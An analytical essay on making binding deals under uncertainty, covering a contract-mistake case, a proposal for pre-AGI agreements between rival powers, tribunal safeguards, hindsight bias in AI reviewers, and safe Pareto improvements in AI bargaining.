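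The date of the disputed fact doesn't always determine whether an agreement stands. In the Eighth Circuit case *Beihua Sheng v. Starkey Laboratories, Inc* (1997), a former employee had sued Starkey for discrimination. On Friday, December 17, 1993, the trial judge signed an order deciding the case in Starkey's favour. On Monday, before they learned of the order, the parties agreed that Starkey would pay $73,500. Starkey later argued that both sides had been mistaken about an existing fact, because the judge had already ruled when they made the agreement.

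The appeals court upheld the settlement. It doubted that the mistake was fundamental enough, because winners often pay to avoid an appeal. In any case, Starkey had accepted the risk by choosing a certain settlement over an uncertain ruling. The decision depended on which uncertainty the parties had settled to avoid. An AI arbiter could record this when the parties settle by having each list the risks it is accepting.

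### Deals before advanced AI

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for very large deals of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper considers agreements that people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

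Its main example is a deal between the United States and China, each with an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls (a logarithmic utility), it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Together the two sides need only 200 units to prefer a deal, leaving a surplus of 9,800. If one side's chance rises to 90%, the surplus falls to 6,016, and at 99% it falls to 879.

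Forethought proves that the expected surplus shrinks as the odds become clearer, and concludes that both sides should deal as early as possible. But the surplus measures the gain from a deal over no deal at all, so its decline overstates what the sides lose by waiting briefly. Suppose they wait for news that will move the odds to 90–10 one way or the other, and then divide the remaining surplus equally. The favoured side gets about 6,990 and the other about 3,010. Before the news, that prospect is worth about 4,590 to each side, about 8% less than the 5,000 each would get by dealing at once, although the surplus has fallen by 39%. They lose much more if they wait until one side has won.

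If the parties could reopen the division once the facts were known, the effect would be the same as waiting for the facts before agreeing. Forethought sees this problem in treaties that expire after, say, 20 years. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad treaty, but the next treaty will reflect whatever power each side has by then, and both sides may race to be stronger when talks begin.

Other deals depend on how large the total turns out to be, or on the answer to a moral question. Ava might care much more than Ben about having resources if a certain moral theory is correct. They could agree that Ben will give her resources if it is and she will give him resources if it isn't, based on the answer that an AI model chosen in advance gives on an agreed date. If a newer model later gave a different answer, the loser would want to appeal. Ava and Ben should therefore state whether they are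 betting on the truth or on the chosen model's answer on that date, because a bet on the truth might never become final.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* takes the opposing view, that humanity should end the period of acute risk and its time pressure before making any lasting decisions. Forethought takes this worry seriously. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. But when a deal is a form of insurance, everyone who waits to sign remains exposed to the risk it would cover.

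Finality would also need enforcement, because without it a winner that wanted to escape the deal could ignore it instead of appealing. A reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that stronger parties often break deals they made earlier. The full paper suggests AI-controlled systems to enforce the terms, perhaps including a jointly built military force, but leaves open whether such a deal is possible.

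### Safeguards, and what a cap costs

As safeguards, Forethought proposes requiring parties to show that they understand the deal, capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, and letting a tribunal void deals that a party had seriously misjudged given what was knowable at the time. The test of understanding comes before signing, so it doesn't threaten finality, although people would disagree about how strict to make it.

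A cap on how much the parties share preserves much of the benefit of sharing. Suppose A and B each put 10% of whatever they end up with into a pot and split it. The winner then has 95 and the loser 5, which gives each an expected utility of 5.99, equivalent to a guaranteed 36. Sharing a tenth of the prize provides over 40% of the benefit of sharing all of it, because the first few units matter most to a party that would otherwise have nothing. The cap also reduces the winner's potential gain from reopening the deal, from 50 to 5.

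### Could a tribunal void only the mistaken deals?

Voiding an agreement is much harder to get right. Forethought asks who would decide and how they would tell a genuine mistake from regret. It hopes that growing wisdom and help from AI would make this feasible, but doesn't give a procedure for it.

In the example, an equal split is a good deal for A as long as its chance of winning is below about 71%. Suppose that one deal in ten was a mistake for A, because the evidence at signing gave it a 90% chance of winning, and that A had an even chance in the rest. If A wins, the probability that its deal was a mistake rises from 10% to about 17%. A win is therefore some evidence of a mistake, but if A complained every time it won, five out of six complaints would be about sound deals.

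A reviewer who knows the result is likely to give it too much weight. A reviewer who understands more because years have passed will usually also know who won. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting bias in news, defines hindsight bias as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand. An AI reviewer may have learned the result in training even if nobody mentions it in the file, and *HindsightBench* (2026) proposes an audit for this kind of problem. The tribunal could use a model trained before the result, but that model might share the parties' misunderstanding.

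Voiding also gives the complaining party a free option. If A can void the deal after winning and keep it after losing, A gets 100 and B gets nothing in the first case, and each gets 50 in the second. A would then have a reason to sign carelessly.

Adjusting the terms avoids this. The UNIDROIT Principles already let courts adjust a contract that gave one side an excessive and unjustified advantage at signing. If A's chance of winning was really 90%, a deal giving A 90 units and B 10, whoever won, would have been better for both than no deal. With a valid complaint, A would then gain 40 units whether it won or lost, so it would have good reason to complain before the result.

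The tribunal could therefore hear complaints about the odds only until the result arrives. It would have to judge them on the evidence available at signing, because a party whose odds had improved since then would also want better terms. After the result, it could accept only complaints that don't depend on who won, such as a proven claim that A was shown the wrong contract, along with standard grounds such as fraud.

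With these limits, an appeal body could void or adjust misconceived deals without reopening every deal that merely turned out badly. Some errors would also be tolerable. Wrongly voiding 10% of sound deals would reduce the benefit from sound deals by about 12%, and wrongly voiding 30% would reduce it by about a third. But the body would miss misjudgements that people recognise only years later, which are the ones that most worry those who would rather wait.

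### Renegotiation that has to benefit everyone

Parties can also agree in advance to revise an outcome only if the revision leaves none of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on such terms and calls them safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one changes how the parties bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

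DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both parties get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own party's favourite, expecting the other to give way. A renegotiation program changes only what follows such a clash:

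1. Each party submits a program containing its ordinary strategy and a rule for which revised outcomes it would accept.
2. The programs read each other and work out what the ordinary strategies would produce.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both rules pick the same improvement, the programs adopt it.
4. Otherwise, the ordinary outcome stands.

Here both programs could accept the third slot, so each party gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party never expects to lose by adding such a rule, provided it is certain that the others won't punish it. In a more elaborate version of the rule, each party names a set of acceptable outcomes. Under further assumptions, each party is then sure to do at least as well as in its least favorite efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse.

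This guarantee would add nothing for two firms dividing 100, because a firm that gives way completely still gets its outside option, the same as it would get with no deal. The guarantee is valuable when reaching no deal is worse than surrendering, as it can be in a war.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni makes such terms part of a longer process. AI systems first make commitments in stages, for instance by ruling out any share below half, and choose when to look at each other's commitments. Once each knows the other's full program, the programs bargain. An AI system could keep its demands separate from a "conditional renegotiation wrapper" that would revise the outcome if the demands clashed.

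*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in 2026, assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni doesn't expect relaxing these assumptions to change much for safe Pareto improvements. That expectation is doubtful for an AI arbiter, because private outside options forced it to refuse some worthwhile deals.

The prospect of renegotiation may also lead parties to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a party that demands 60% whether or not the other side accepts a renegotiation term, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse one. The term helps once the demands are fixed, but expecting it has raised them. The Center hasn't settled which test a party's demands should have to pass. A right to appeal can inflate reports in the same way, as when B claimed 30 only to have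 something to appeal.

### How this differs from an appeal

An appeal can take money from one party and give it to another. This can't happen under a term that allows only changes that benefit every party. Such a term prevents parties from reopening bets they lost, but it also leaves many errors uncorrected.

| Complaint | Successful appeal | Term that must benefit everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The winner regrets sharing the prize | Takes 50 from the loser | No change |
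| The arbiter swapped two numbers | Returns 10 to A | No change, because B would lose 10 |
| The arbiter wrongly found no surplus | Restores the 70 | Restores the 70 |

Parties to an insurance-like deal can therefore include such a term without weakening the insurance. In a computed bargain, the term would have to exclude the arbiter's deliberate refusals.

The term also has to make the tribunal measure gains from the ruling in force, rather than from the threatened appeal. When A paid B 8 to drop a hopeless appeal, both did better than they would have if the appeal had gone ahead, so a tribunal that measured from the threatened appeal would count the payment as an improvement for everyone.

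Safe Pareto improvements take threats as given. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, A demands half of the influence over a future AI's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs replace that threat with a contest in which each tries to take over without the device. Both do better than if B set off the device, and neither lowers its demand. The method is designed to leave demands unchanged so that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. It therefore can't correct a settlement that was unfair from the start.
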